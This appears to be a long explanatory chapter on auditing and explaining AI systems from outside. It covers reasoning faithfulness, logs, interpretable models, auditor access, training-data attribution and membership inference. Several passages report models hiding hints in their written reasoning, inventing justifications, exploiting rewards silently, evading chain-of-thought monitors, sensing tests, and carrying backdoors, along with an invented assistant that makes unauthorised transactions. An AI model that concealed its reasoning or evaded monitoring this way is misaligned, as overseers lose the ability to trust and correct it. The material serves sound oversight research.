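Developers already sell fine-tuning to ordinary customers. Charnock and colleagues (January 2026) mention GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service as an example. Activations of closed models are much harder to get. According to the same paper, even outside evaluators who test models before release can often only query them, sometimes with access to the written reasoning. Researchers can instead record activations from a model with downloadable weights, but their findings may not hold for a closed model.

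### Written reasoning

The reasoning that a language model writes before its answer is part of the computation, because the model produces each new token from all the text so far, including this reasoning. But the network does many calculations for each token and outputs only the token. A factor that never appears in the text can determine the answer, and the model can then write an argument for that answer. The written reasoning is therefore evidence about how the model reached its answer, but it isn't a direct record of the computation.

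In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested how often models leave out a reason that affected their answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A or that the model has gained unauthorised access to the correct answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer after a hint was added, the hint had probably caused the change. The researchers then checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* gives the results.

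| How often the reasoning mentioned a hint that the model had used | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| All hints | 25% | 39% |
| Potentially harmful hints, such as unauthorised access | 20% | 29% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning averaged 2,064 tokens when it didn't mention a hint and 1,439 when it did, so the models weren't leaving out hints to save space. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. Techzine's *Transparency in AI reasoning process falls short* reports that the models learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. One model that had received a hint towards a wrong medical answer wrote a long, fictitious justification for it.

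Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a reply by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who dispute this test as a measure of faithfulness. They showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. This makes the low percentages less alarming, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to learn from the reasoning whether there was a hint.

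Made-up justifications seem to be much rarer without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found post-hoc rationalisation at rates of 13% for GPT-4o-mini, 7% for Claude Haiku 3.5, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on. These figures are compatible with Anthropic's, which cover only answers that a hint had changed. Most ordinary answers have no hidden reason of this kind that an explanation could omit.

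The best argument for reading a model's written reasoning is that some tasks are too hard for the model to do without writing out part of the work. Dhoot's *LLM CoTs remain monitorable* repeated and extended an experiment by Emmons and others, using 11 models from six families. The models often followed simple hints without mentioning them, but hardly ever did so when a hint required some calculation to reveal the answer.

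This protection weakens as models improve. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI's Astra can do much more than its predecessor without writing anything down, and has more control over what it does write. TNW (2026) reported that its reasoning was also harder to monitor when it tried to evade oversight. In July 2025, about forty researchers, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had asked developers to measure how well people can monitor each model's reasoning and publish the results.

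#### Using the reasoning to catch misbehaviour

Written reasoning can be very useful to someone looking for misconduct. OpenAI's paper *CoT Monitoring* describes a training run in which a model often wrote openly about how it would cheat on a task. GPT-4o, prompted to read this reasoning, was very effective at catching the cheating. The reasoning can also reveal things the answer doesn't, such as a suspicion of being tested. Exame reports that OpenAI checked six models for this and found that, depending on the model, they wrote of such a suspicion in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of episodes from real use of OpenAI's coding tool. An investigator whose queries look like a test may therefore be explaining how a model behaves when it suspects a test.

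But a convincing text can also mislead. In a simulation, the UK's AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations by GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Exame notes that OpenAI published neither the number of cases nor a reason for the drop in detection, and that other studies have found that seeing the reasoning helps. The two models may share blind spots because they come from the same family, or the reasoning may have made the violations sound acceptable.

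Training can stop a model's written reasoning from reflecting its behaviour. If a developer penalises a model for writing about shortcuts, the model may keep taking them and only learn not to mention them. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that, according to Google's safety report on that model, the company avoids training directly against the monitors that read the reasoning, so that the monitors stay useful. Outsiders who rely on a closed model's reasoning need to know whether its developer has done the same, and they can't tell from the reasoning alone.

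*Beyond the Black Box*, by Siegel and Turpin of the training-data company Scale, describes training models to report when a cue in the prompt had influenced them. The models still learned to exploit cues when that earned them rewards, but they almost always reported it, even for kinds of cue left out of the training. An auditor would still have to use queries to check these reports, since a model could learn to mention every cue, including those it had not used.

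A reason that appears in the text is much more useful for explanation than the absence of one. If the bank's model writes that an applicant's address is in a bad area and then refuses the loan, the investigator has a good lead and can test it by changing the address. If the model doesn't mention the address, the investigator has learned almost nothing about whether it mattered.

#### What providers show

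Providers differ in how much of a model's reasoning text they show users. In 2025, DeepSeek R1 and Anthropic's Claude models displayed their reasoning, while OpenAI deliberately made the reasoning of o1 and o3 less visible. Anthropic's tests left out o1 and o3 for that reason. Google showed the full reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then replaced it with summaries. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* quotes developers who could no longer work out where the model had gone wrong. *Massive Regression*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes having used the full text to spot and correct the model's misunderstandings.

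A summary of a model's reasoning, like an explanation of a mimic model, can go wrong at two steps. The reasoning may leave out factors that affected the answer, and the summary may leave out parts of the reasoning. If the provider shows only the answer, the user must again rely on queries.

Outside evaluators may get more access than ordinary users, but with conditions. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked the AI Security Institute to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. The institute said this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

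### Deployment records

A company that uses another firm's model can't see inside it, but it can record everything it sends to the model and everything the model does. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented incident to show how much this helps. In it, a financial advisory firm runs an assistant built on another company's language model. The assistant has a system prompt, a searchable document store, each client's conversation history, and a tool for carrying out transactions, with checks on when it may use the tool. Over several weeks it steers clients toward a fraudulent product, and finally it makes an unauthorised transaction.

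Three parties investigate several possible causes. Someone may have slipped bad examples into the data used to fine-tune the model, planted a false document in the store, or hidden instructions in text the assistant read. The model's maker may have released a faulty update, or the checks on transactions may have been too weak.

| Investigator | What it can collect | What it concludes | Confidence |
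|---|---|---|---|
| The advisory firm | Prompts, conversations, the document store, and logs of the assistant's actions and the checks | The suspicious document alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour, and the checks ran as configured | Medium |
| The model's maker | The parameters, fine-tuning data and training settings | The behaviour traces back to bad examples in the fine-tuning data | High |
| The regulator | Reported outputs, plus whatever the others hand over | The harmful behaviour was systematic, but its cause could lie in the model or in its inputs | Low |

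The firm can rule out possible causes by replaying a conversation with and without the suspicious document, much as an investigator resubmits a loan application with one feature changed. The result suggests that the cause is in the model rather than the document, but the firm can't look inside the model. The regulator can't run even this test, because the maker has already updated the model by the time the regulator investigates. The regulator has to study a stand-in.

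Dehghantanha and Homayoun chose the incident's cause and findings themselves, so it illustrates their argument but doesn't test it. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tried their procedure on a collection of real investigations. "High confidence" also needs some qualification, because they warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training examples are often approximate in large models and provide indications rather than proof. The company holding the strongest evidence may also have the most to lose from it.

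Some records disappear much sooner than others. Activations may last only until the next request overwrites them. The full text the model received, including any retrieved documents, is usually lost once the request ends unless someone has logged it. A document store survives but keeps changing. Parameters and training data last longest, but usually only the maker has them. A firm that starts keeping records only after an incident will therefore have lost much of its own evidence.

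Dehghantanha and Homayoun also want a way to prove which version of a model, with which settings and documents, produced a given output. Without it, the regulator has to assume that the model it examines is the one that caused the harm.

The AI Act will make some records compulsory once its rules for high-risk systems apply. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically, in enough detail to reconstruct how they functioned, and Article 19 covers how long providers keep the logs.

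Even a simple log would solve the problem of the invented lender's hidden area if each entry showed whether the system had found the applicant's address on the list.

### Models that are partly readable

An owner can also build a model so that one part of it is readable. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)*, add an unreadable term to an ordinary additive model:

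f(x) = g₀ + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₘ(xₘ) + κ(x).

Each g is a curve for one feature, which a person can read as in any additive model. The last term, κ, is a set of boosted decision trees that can use all the features at once to capture combinations that the curves miss. Each training round adjusts the curves while keeping the trees fixed, then adds a small tree that corrects some of the remaining error. Penalties limit the number of features with a curve and the size of the trees.

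To measure how much of the work the readable part does, Wang and colleagues divide the variation in outcomes that the curves explain alone by the variation that the whole model explains:

π-score = R²(curves alone) / R²(whole model).

The table shows four of the eight datasets. Each error is the model's squared error divided by the squared error from always predicting the average, so lower is better. XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, represents fully unreadable models.

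| What the model predicts | XGBoost | Combined model | Ordinary additive model | π-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of Parkinson's symptoms | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 90% |
| Quality of wine | 0.499 | 0.519 | 0.675 | 68% |
| A property of protein structures | 0.361 | 0.359 | 0.681 | 48% |
| Household energy use | 0.420 | 0.448 | 0.833 | 20% |

The combined model predicted about as well as XGBoost on these datasets. It also beat EBM, the additive model with pair terms, on seven of the eight datasets and tied on the other. How much of the combined model a person can read depends on the problem. Where additive models do badly, as with energy use, it relies mostly on its trees, and the curves explain only a fifth of what it does.

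A high π-score doesn't guarantee that the readable part contains the reason for a particular decision. The invented lender's formula can be split this way into a readable part, 45 + 30A + 20B − 30C, and a remainder that is always +5 or −5. If all eight applicants count equally, the readable part explains about 96% of the variation in scores. Yet a new customer with a stable income outside the high-risk areas is refused solely because of the remainder. The readable part gives 75, which is enough for approval, and the remainder lowers the score to 70.

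A model can also use a feature that has no curve. Wang and colleagues trained versions that could have curves for at most eight features. On one dataset, the error stayed at 0.045 while the π-score fell from 82% to 33%. The trees had evidently captured the effects that the missing curves would have shown. A lender could therefore publish a readable part with no curve for an applicant's area and still penalise the area in the unreadable part.

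In a survey, 57 students rated a combined model with a 10% unreadable share almost as easy to understand as a linear model with the same number of terms, and easier than a linear model with 14 features. When the unreadable share rose to 40%, the ratings fell, and some students called the model vague and less trustworthy. The ratings measure how clear the explanation seemed, not whether the students would have noticed a case like the refused applicant's, where the small unreadable share determines the decision.

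### Giving auditors more without releasing the model

An owner who won't publish a model may still let a few auditors examine it closely. The simplest arrangement is a secure room at the developer's offices, where auditors can work with the parameters but can't take them away. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to only part of the audit team, under a strict nondisclosure agreement. They suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive even for that, though the auditors would then have to trust the summary.

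Secure rooms are expensive because auditors have to be there in person. Casper and colleagues also doubt that, without legal support, developers can hold auditors to confidentiality as firmly as they hold their own employees. Time can be as limited as access. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is hardly enough time to design a new test, let alone work out why a model does something.

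Auditors can work remotely if the developer runs their code for them. In one proposal that Casper and colleagues describe, the developer provides a mock model and mock data, which the auditors can inspect fully. The auditors use these to write and debug their tests. The developer then runs the finished tests on the real model and returns the results.

It is hard to decide which results are safe to return. A small sample of the parameters reveals little about a large model. But if an auditor's code returns each activation together with its product with a parameter, dividing the product by the activation gives the parameter, and enough such results would reproduce the model. The developer therefore needs to be able to refuse some requests, but could also use that power to block an embarrassing test. Casper and colleagues propose a process in which someone else settles such disputes. They consider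 it an open research problem to design an interface that is flexible, comprehensive and secure at once.

Cryptography could reduce the need for trust. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The lender could publish a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties the lender to one formula, and later prove that this formula gave a certain applicant a score of 40. This would show that the lender hadn't changed the formula since publishing the commitment, which the regulator in the financial-advice incident had no way to check, but it wouldn't explain the score. The lender could come closer to an explanation by proving, for instance, that renting plays no part in the formula. A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor, could also run an auditor's test on a secret model without showing the model to the auditor.

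Proofs of this kind are much easier for a formula with five parameters than for a network with billions. Charnock and colleagues expect that both tools will have to become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before developers can use them reliably at scale. Enclaves, for example, still require all parties to be online at the same time.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible, for organisational as well as technical reasons.

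## When the training data is hidden

An auditor who can study every parameter of a model in a secure room may never see its training data. Many questions can be answered without that data. For example, someone who wants to know whether a lender's model penalises renters can query it. Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that answers to queries are more conclusive than other evidence because they definitely come from the system.

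Other questions do depend on the training data: which examples led to a particular output, whether a model had already seen the questions in a test, and what a typical input looks like. Companies keep this data to themselves partly to protect trade secrets and people's privacy. Outsiders can sometimes infer whether a developer used certain texts or what mix of languages it used, but they can't trace an output to its sources without the data.

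### Tracing an output to training examples

Suppose the invented lender chose its penalty for high-risk areas after estimating how often people there default. It had records of ten borrowers from those areas, four of whom had defaulted, so it estimated a rate of 40%. To see how much one of those four affected the estimate, the lender can leave that person out and recalculate. Three defaults among nine borrowers gives a rate of 33.3%, so including the person raised the estimate by 6.7 percentage points.

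Doing the same for a neural network would mean training it again for every example left out. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the result from a single trained model:

change in f(x) if example i were left out ≈ (1/n) × ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ).

Here f(x) is the model's output for the case x, n is the number of training examples, and L(zᵢ) is the model's error on training example zᵢ. The symbol ∇ means the gradient with respect to the parameters, so ∇f(x) shows how changing each parameter would alter the output, and ∇L(zᵢ) shows how it would alter the error on zᵢ. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the error, averaged over all the training examples, and it measures how tightly the data as a whole constrain the parameters. The formula in effect divides by H, so a single example has less influence when the constraint is tighter.

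The lender's estimate has only one parameter, the default rate. If the error is half the squared difference between the rate and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 for repayment), then ∇f(x) and H are both 1. For a borrower who defaulted, ∇L(zᵢ) is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. Dividing by ten gives a fall of 6 points, close to the true 6.7. For a borrower who repaid, the formula gives a rise of 4 points, close to the true 4.4.

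The three parts of the formula show why an outsider needs both the parameters and the data.

| Part of the formula | Parameters needed? | Training data needed |
|---|---|---|
| ∇f(x) | Yes | None |
| ∇L(zᵢ) | Yes | Example i |
| H | Yes | All of it |

Of the three parts, someone with only the parameters can calculate just ∇f(x), and someone with only the data can't calculate any. They could train their own model on the data, but they would then be measuring influence on that model.

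An investigator who has the parameters and suspects a particular document can apply the formula by calculating both gradients and estimating H from similar text. But the formula gives a number for any document, even one the developer never used, so the investigator would first have to establish that the document was in the training data.

Influence functions are hard to compute for large models, even for developers with full access to the model and its training data. A model with a billion parameters has an H with a billion billion entries, so researchers must approximate it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes influence functions as effective on a small scale but intractable for training data of trillions of tokens. Guide Labs instead built attribution to training data into Steerling-8B from the start.

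### Choosing a typical input

SHAP compares a model's output for a case with its average output for a background sample, which the model's owner would normally draw from the training data. An outsider has to use a substitute, and that can change the explanation.

The lender's applicant who scores 100 is an existing customer with a stable income who lives outside the high-risk areas. Suppose only 10% of the people in the lender's training data live in those areas, but the outsider uses a sample in which 50% do. In both datasets, half the people have a stable income and half are existing customers, and income stability, customer status and area are unrelated to one another.

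| Background sample | Average score | Income | Customer status | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's training data | 67 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 3 |
| The outsider's substitute | 55 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 15 |

The area is the least important feature with the lender's data, but it counts for more than customer status with the substitute data. More queries to the lender's system wouldn't reduce the difference between the two rows.

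Wachter and colleagues' counterfactual search and Bastani and colleagues' surrogate trees both depend on what typical inputs look like. If an outsider's examples differ from the lender's real applicants, the search may favour the wrong changes and the tree may describe people who rarely apply.

### Testing whether a model has seen a text

A language model that answers an exam question correctly may have worked out the answer or remembered it from training. Membership inference means using a model's behaviour to find out whether a particular text was in its training data. It generally requires the probabilities that the model assigns to the text's tokens, so written answers alone are usually not enough.

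Training makes a model assign higher probabilities to the texts it learns from. The simplest test therefore averages the log-probabilities of a text's tokens and treats a high average as a sign that the text was in the data. The trouble is that some texts are predictable anyway. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, describe a correction that uses a second model, called a reference model:

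score = average log-probability under the tested model − average log-probability under the reference model.

Suppose a common legal phrase averages −0.5 under both models, and an obscure report averages −2.1 under the tested model and −2.4 under the reference. The phrase scores 0 and the report scores 0.3, so the report is more suspicious, even though the tested model predicts it much less well. Ideally, the two models would differ only in that the reference model's developer left the text in question out of the training data.

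Because such a model is hard to obtain, researchers have also devised tests that don't need one. One takes account of how far a standard compression program, zlib, can shrink the text. Another compares the text with slightly altered copies of itself, and a third uses only the tokens to which the model being tested assigned the lowest probabilities.

#### Why the results have been poor

Some early papers reported an AUC of about 0.8, where random guessing would score 0.5. But they often used older texts as examples of training data and texts from after the model's cut-off date as examples of unused data. Older and newer texts differ in subject and wording, so a test could succeed by telling old texts from new ones. Das and others later showed that classifiers with no access to the model could beat the reported results on several of these benchmarks.

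Duan and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters. They took the used and unused texts from the training and test portions of the same public collection, the Pile. No method reached an AUC of 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code. One explanation they offer is that developers usually train on each text about once, among an enormous number of others, so a single text leaves little trace. The other is that the used and unused texts overlap. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the unused Wikipedia articles appeared somewhere in the training data.

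The tests might also have been too weak. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. Each reference model is trained on a random half of a dataset, so about half of them have been trained on any given text. The investigator then checks whether the tested model's error on the text looks more like the errors of the models trained on it or of those that weren't. For models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, trained once on each text, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70, which is better than guessing. But each test used 128 reference models, and few outsiders could afford to train even one of frontier size.

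*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), the newest broad comparison, tests 18 methods on the OLMo 2 models, which have between 1 and 32 billion parameters. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has published all the training data for these models, so outsiders can verify what is in it. Shi and colleagues matched texts used in training with unused texts by vocabulary, and by quality and date where they could. A classifier that only counted words could not tell the two groups apart. The best average AUC was 0.68, achieved by zlib, one of the simplest methods. Collections of mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other data. When the team deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs moved by as much as 0.42, so a poorly chosen comparison could easily lead an investigator to the wrong conclusion.

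#### A controlled experiment

Even 0.68 may be too high, because the texts in that comparison could still differ in how predictable they are. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) controlled for predictability in an experiment on the smallest OLMo 2 model.

1. They collected 7,814 pairs of documents. The two documents in a pair came from the same kind of source and were about equally long and equally hard for an earlier version of the model to predict.
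2. They tossed a coin to decide which document in each pair to put into the training data and which to hold back.
3. They repeated a late stage of the model's training, which covers 50 billion tokens, with the chosen documents replacing 0.135% of the text.
4. They compared the result with Ai2's own model, which had learned from the same data in the same order apart from the replacements.

Ai2's model is thus an almost perfect reference, and no real outsider would have one like it. The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents, where the model saw one document once and never saw the other. Without a reference, the best method had an AUC of 0.57, and zlib had only 0.52.

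| Reference model | AUC | Pairs needed to detect a collection |
|---|---|---|
| Public version from before this training stage | 0.60 | 87 |
| Model trained on the same data in another order | 0.75 | 14 |
| Ai2's matching model | 0.77 | 13 |

An AUC of 0.77 supports very few conclusions about individual documents. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the documents not used in training, the method caught only 3.8% of those that were used. If one in 500 candidate documents had been in the training data, more than 99% of the flagged documents would be false alarms. Documents repeated in the training data are much easier to detect. Among scientific papers, the method caught 6% of those the model had seen once and 79% of those it had seen eight times, although the 79% figure comes from only about 100 pairs.

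Evidence about a whole collection is much stronger, because the differences between documents partly average out. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, had already succeeded by combining evidence from many paragraphs. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, 13 pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the collection had been in the training data, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

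This result depends on having unused documents that closely match the used ones. Training on some scientific papers also made the model better at predicting other papers that weren't in its training data. The average log-probability per token rose by 0.042 for those other papers, and being in the training data added only another 0.023. A newspaper checking whether a developer had used its articles would therefore need similar articles that the developer couldn't have had, such as unpublished ones from the same period. If it compared its articles with ordinary text, it might only detect that the model had been trained on a lot of news.

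A negative result also doesn't rule out that a model was trained on the same content in different wording. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, a 2026 paper on these tests, points out that a paraphrase can carry the same information as the original text without matching it. When Duan and colleagues changed a few words in texts that the models had seen, the tests classified the altered versions as unused, often more confidently than they did texts that really were unused. If a developer trained a model on reworded exam questions, a test on the original wording might well miss this.

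### Estimating the mixture from a tokenizer

Developers often publish a model's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, because customers pay by the token and want to estimate their costs. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that many tokenizers reveal the rough proportions of different languages and computer code in the data used to build them.

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. To build one, a developer starts with text divided into single bytes, which for English are mostly letters, spaces and punctuation marks. A program finds the most common adjacent pair, merges it into a new token everywhere, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. The tokenizer contains the list of merges in order. Each merge shows that one pair was more common than every other pair at that point, which limits the possible mixtures of training data.

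Suppose a developer used only English and computer code, and that three pairs occur at these invented rates.

| Pair | Per 1,000 characters of English | Per 1,000 characters of code |
|---|---|---|
| Two spaces | 5 | 45 |
| "t" and "h" | 30 | 10 |
| "s" and "e" | 10 | 30 |

If the tokenizer merged two spaces first, they must have been at least as common as "th" in the mixture. With c as the share of code,

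5(1 − c) + 45c ≥ 30(1 − c) + 10c,

so c is at least 25/60, or about 42%. If "th" came next, ahead of "se", then

30(1 − c) + 10c ≥ 10(1 − c) + 30c,

so c is at most 50%. Two merges have already narrowed the share of code to between 42% and 50%, and a real list has tens of thousands.

Hayase and colleagues apply the same reasoning to many categories at once. They count pairs in sample texts from each category, write an inequality for every merge and every competing pair, and use a computer to find the proportions that fit best. Some inequalities will conflict because sample texts never match the developer's data exactly, so the program allows violations but keeps their total as small as possible.

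To measure accuracy, the team built 100 tokenizers from known mixtures for each setting. The published errors correspond to the following typical errors in a category's share.

| Mixture | Typical error | Typical error of random guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 human languages | 0.015 percentage points | 12 points |
| 5 programming languages | 0.06 points | 20 points |
| 5 kinds of English text, such as books and web pages | 1.3 points | 20 points |

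Languages are easiest to separate because their common letter pairs differ most. These figures are for sample texts drawn from the same source as the tokenizer's data. When the team estimated the rates for ten languages from Wikipedia instead of the general web text behind the tokenizers, the typical error rose to 1.7 points. An outsider studying a commercial tokenizer also lacks text from its source, but an error of 1.7 points is still small enough to tell a mostly English mixture from a multilingual one.

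The team estimated that the training data for GPT-2's tokenizer was 99% English, which agrees with what OpenAI had disclosed about GPT-2. They estimated that the data was 63% code for GPT-3.5's tokenizer, 58% code for an early Claude tokenizer, and 39% non-English text for GPT-4o's.

These percentages describe the tokenizer's training data, which may differ from the model's. For Meta's first Llama model, the method estimated that 23% of the data was books, whereas Meta reported 4.5% for the model itself. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta built the tokenizer from a different mixture. Developers also reuse tokenizers. GPT-4 uses the same tokenizer as GPT-3.5, so the method can't detect any change in the training data between them. The method also needs a public list of merges, which Anthropic stopped providing with Claude 3.

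### Searching open training data

When the training data is open, an investigator can look up whether a text was in it. Ai2's OLMoTrace, released in 2025, does this for everything a model writes. For the largest OLMo 2 model, it searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) in about 4.5 seconds for a typical reply.

1. The program finds the longest passages in the reply that also occur word for word in the training data.
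2. It keeps the passages that are least likely to occur by chance, which tend to be long or to contain rare words.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by how closely they relate to the user's question and the whole reply.

The search is fast because Ai2 has already sorted the training text alphabetically from every starting point, so the program can find a passage much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary.

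In one example, an OLMo model correctly solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, and OLMoTrace found a line of its calculation word for word in the training data. The match is a reason to doubt that the model invented the step, but it doesn't show that the model learned it from that document. Many other documents may contain the same calculation in different words, and the model might have written the same line even if Ai2 had removed the matching document from the training data. Liu and colleagues warn users not to read the matches as causes of the output. In the lender's case, a past defaulter with the same address as an applicant would be a match of this kind. To learn whether that person's default affected the penalty, the lender would have to recalculate the penalty without it or use an influence function.

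Exact matching also misses sources that a model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a preliminary test on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on very short pieces, but on pieces longer than 15 tokens, each new name interrupted the match and the true source no longer ranked first. Finding no match is therefore weak evidence that a model's answer is original.

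The developer of a closed model could run the same kind of search on its own training data, but an outsider can't. Many companies keep this data secret even when they publish the model's parameters.

### What developers disclose

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, using a template from the European Commission. California has a similar law. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) assessed the five summaries they could find by March 2026. Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus, but the one for Microsoft's Phi failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published any. Small teams had managed to write summaries, so the cost is a poor excuse for the largest companies.

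*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar reluctance. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, 20 of which concern training data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Part of the fall may come from stricter scoring and a different group of companies. This edition set stricter criteria for several indicators, according to the index's website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025).

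Companies that release their models' parameters tended to score higher than those that don't, but they fell into two groups. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its models. Outsiders would need that information to judge whether a high test score reflects ability or memorization, and membership inference is a poor substitute.

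Two of the index's indicators are especially relevant to explanation: whether anyone outside the company has direct access to the data, and whether the company describes the data in enough detail for others to recreate it. Direct access would let an investigator search for a document or, if they also had the model's parameters, estimate the document's influence. A detailed description would at least help outsiders build a close reference model or a realistic background sample. A short public summary isn't enough for any of this, because a list of sources doesn't show which documents the developer kept.

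In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that summaries of a dataset's contents also leave out the practices and reasons that shaped it. The invented lender could truthfully report that it had used 10,000 past loans without revealing that the data excluded everyone it had turned down, because it had no repayment records for them.

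## How much an explanation from outside can establish

An investigator who sends the invented lender's system all eight possible applicants learns every score it can give. Few real systems have so few inputs. With 20 yes-or-no features there are 1,048,576 possible applicants, and someone who tested a million of them would still have 48,576 left to test. If the system answers only yes or no, each untested applicant could get either answer, so 2^48,576 different rules would fit all the results.

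### What queries can prove

Suppose the investigator tests seven of the lender's applicants and leaves out the existing customer without a stable income in a high-risk area (A = 0, B = 1, C = 1). Two formulas fit all seven scores:

f = 50 + 20A + 10B + 20AB − 30C

g = 50 + 20A + 10B + 20AB − 30C + 50(1 − A)BC

The extra term in g is zero for everyone the investigator tested. For the eighth applicant, f gives 30 and g gives 80, so a lender using f would refuse the applicant, while a lender using g would approve them.

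The seven scores don't support choosing f over g. Most people would still bet on f because g looks contrived, which is a reasonable way to judge formulas that people write but a riskier way to judge a neural network, which nobody writes by hand. Someone who tampers with a network's training can give it a backdoor, so that it behaves normally until the input contains a particular trigger. Casper and colleagues include backdoors among the failures that black-box tests can't reliably find. They also state more generally that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a black-box system will behave.

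If an investigator picks 3,000 real applicants at random and the system treats all of them properly, the investigator can be 95% confident that it mistreats fewer than about 1 in 1,000 applicants. This requires no knowledge of the mechanism, but it assumes that future applicants resemble past ones and that the system behaves the same way in a test as in normal use. The second assumption is doubtful for language models, which sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

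Queries can still prove that a system behaves in a certain way. If changing only the address lowers the score every time, the system responds to the address, whatever its mechanism.

Even a complete set of answers doesn't identify the mechanism. One program could calculate the lender's eight scores from the formula and another could look them up in a list, and no one could tell them apart by querying them. The difference wouldn't matter to an applicant, since moving house would have the same effect under both, but it would matter to a supervisor who wanted the lender to remove the penalty for high-risk areas, because that means changing one number in the formula but four entries in the list.

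### When the owner chooses the explanation

Outsiders often get their explanation from the system's owner, who may prefer some explanations to others. Bordt and colleagues ran several small experiments to find out how much choice an owner has among explanations.

| Data | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Personal incomes | Four methods explaining the same prediction by the same model | SHAP gave a large role to the first of 12 features, while the counterfactual method DiCE gave the largest role to the ninth |
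| German credit | The counterfactuals available for one person | More than 100 for each person |
| German credit | Whether a typical person's counterfactuals for boosted trees also worked for logistic regression | Fewer than half did |
| Diabetes | SHAP explanations of a linear model and a random forest that agreed on 94% of predictions | The explanations could differ even where the predictions agreed |
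| Breast cancer | SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy and of the same classifier trained on random labels | Hard to tell apart |

An owner can therefore influence the explanation by choosing the method, its settings or the model itself. On the breast cancer data, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed only one measurement, but a random forest with a similarly low error had none.

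SHAP and DiCE can disagree and both be right, because they answer different questions about a model. Bordt and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that it supports their point, because the owner decides which question to answer. In the breast cancer comparison, SHAP may accurately describe even the classifier trained on random labels, since that classifier still calculates its outputs from the features. The comparison shows that nobody can tell from a sensible-looking explanation whether the model learned anything true. Most of the experiments are illustrations on small datasets, and they don't measure how often an owner could find an explanation that hides a particular fault.

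The invented lender refuses an existing customer with a stable income only because the customer lives in a high-risk area. It could easily produce an explanation that leaves this out by choosing someone from the same area as the baseline, because the address would then get no Shapley points. Owners can also manipulate explanations outright.

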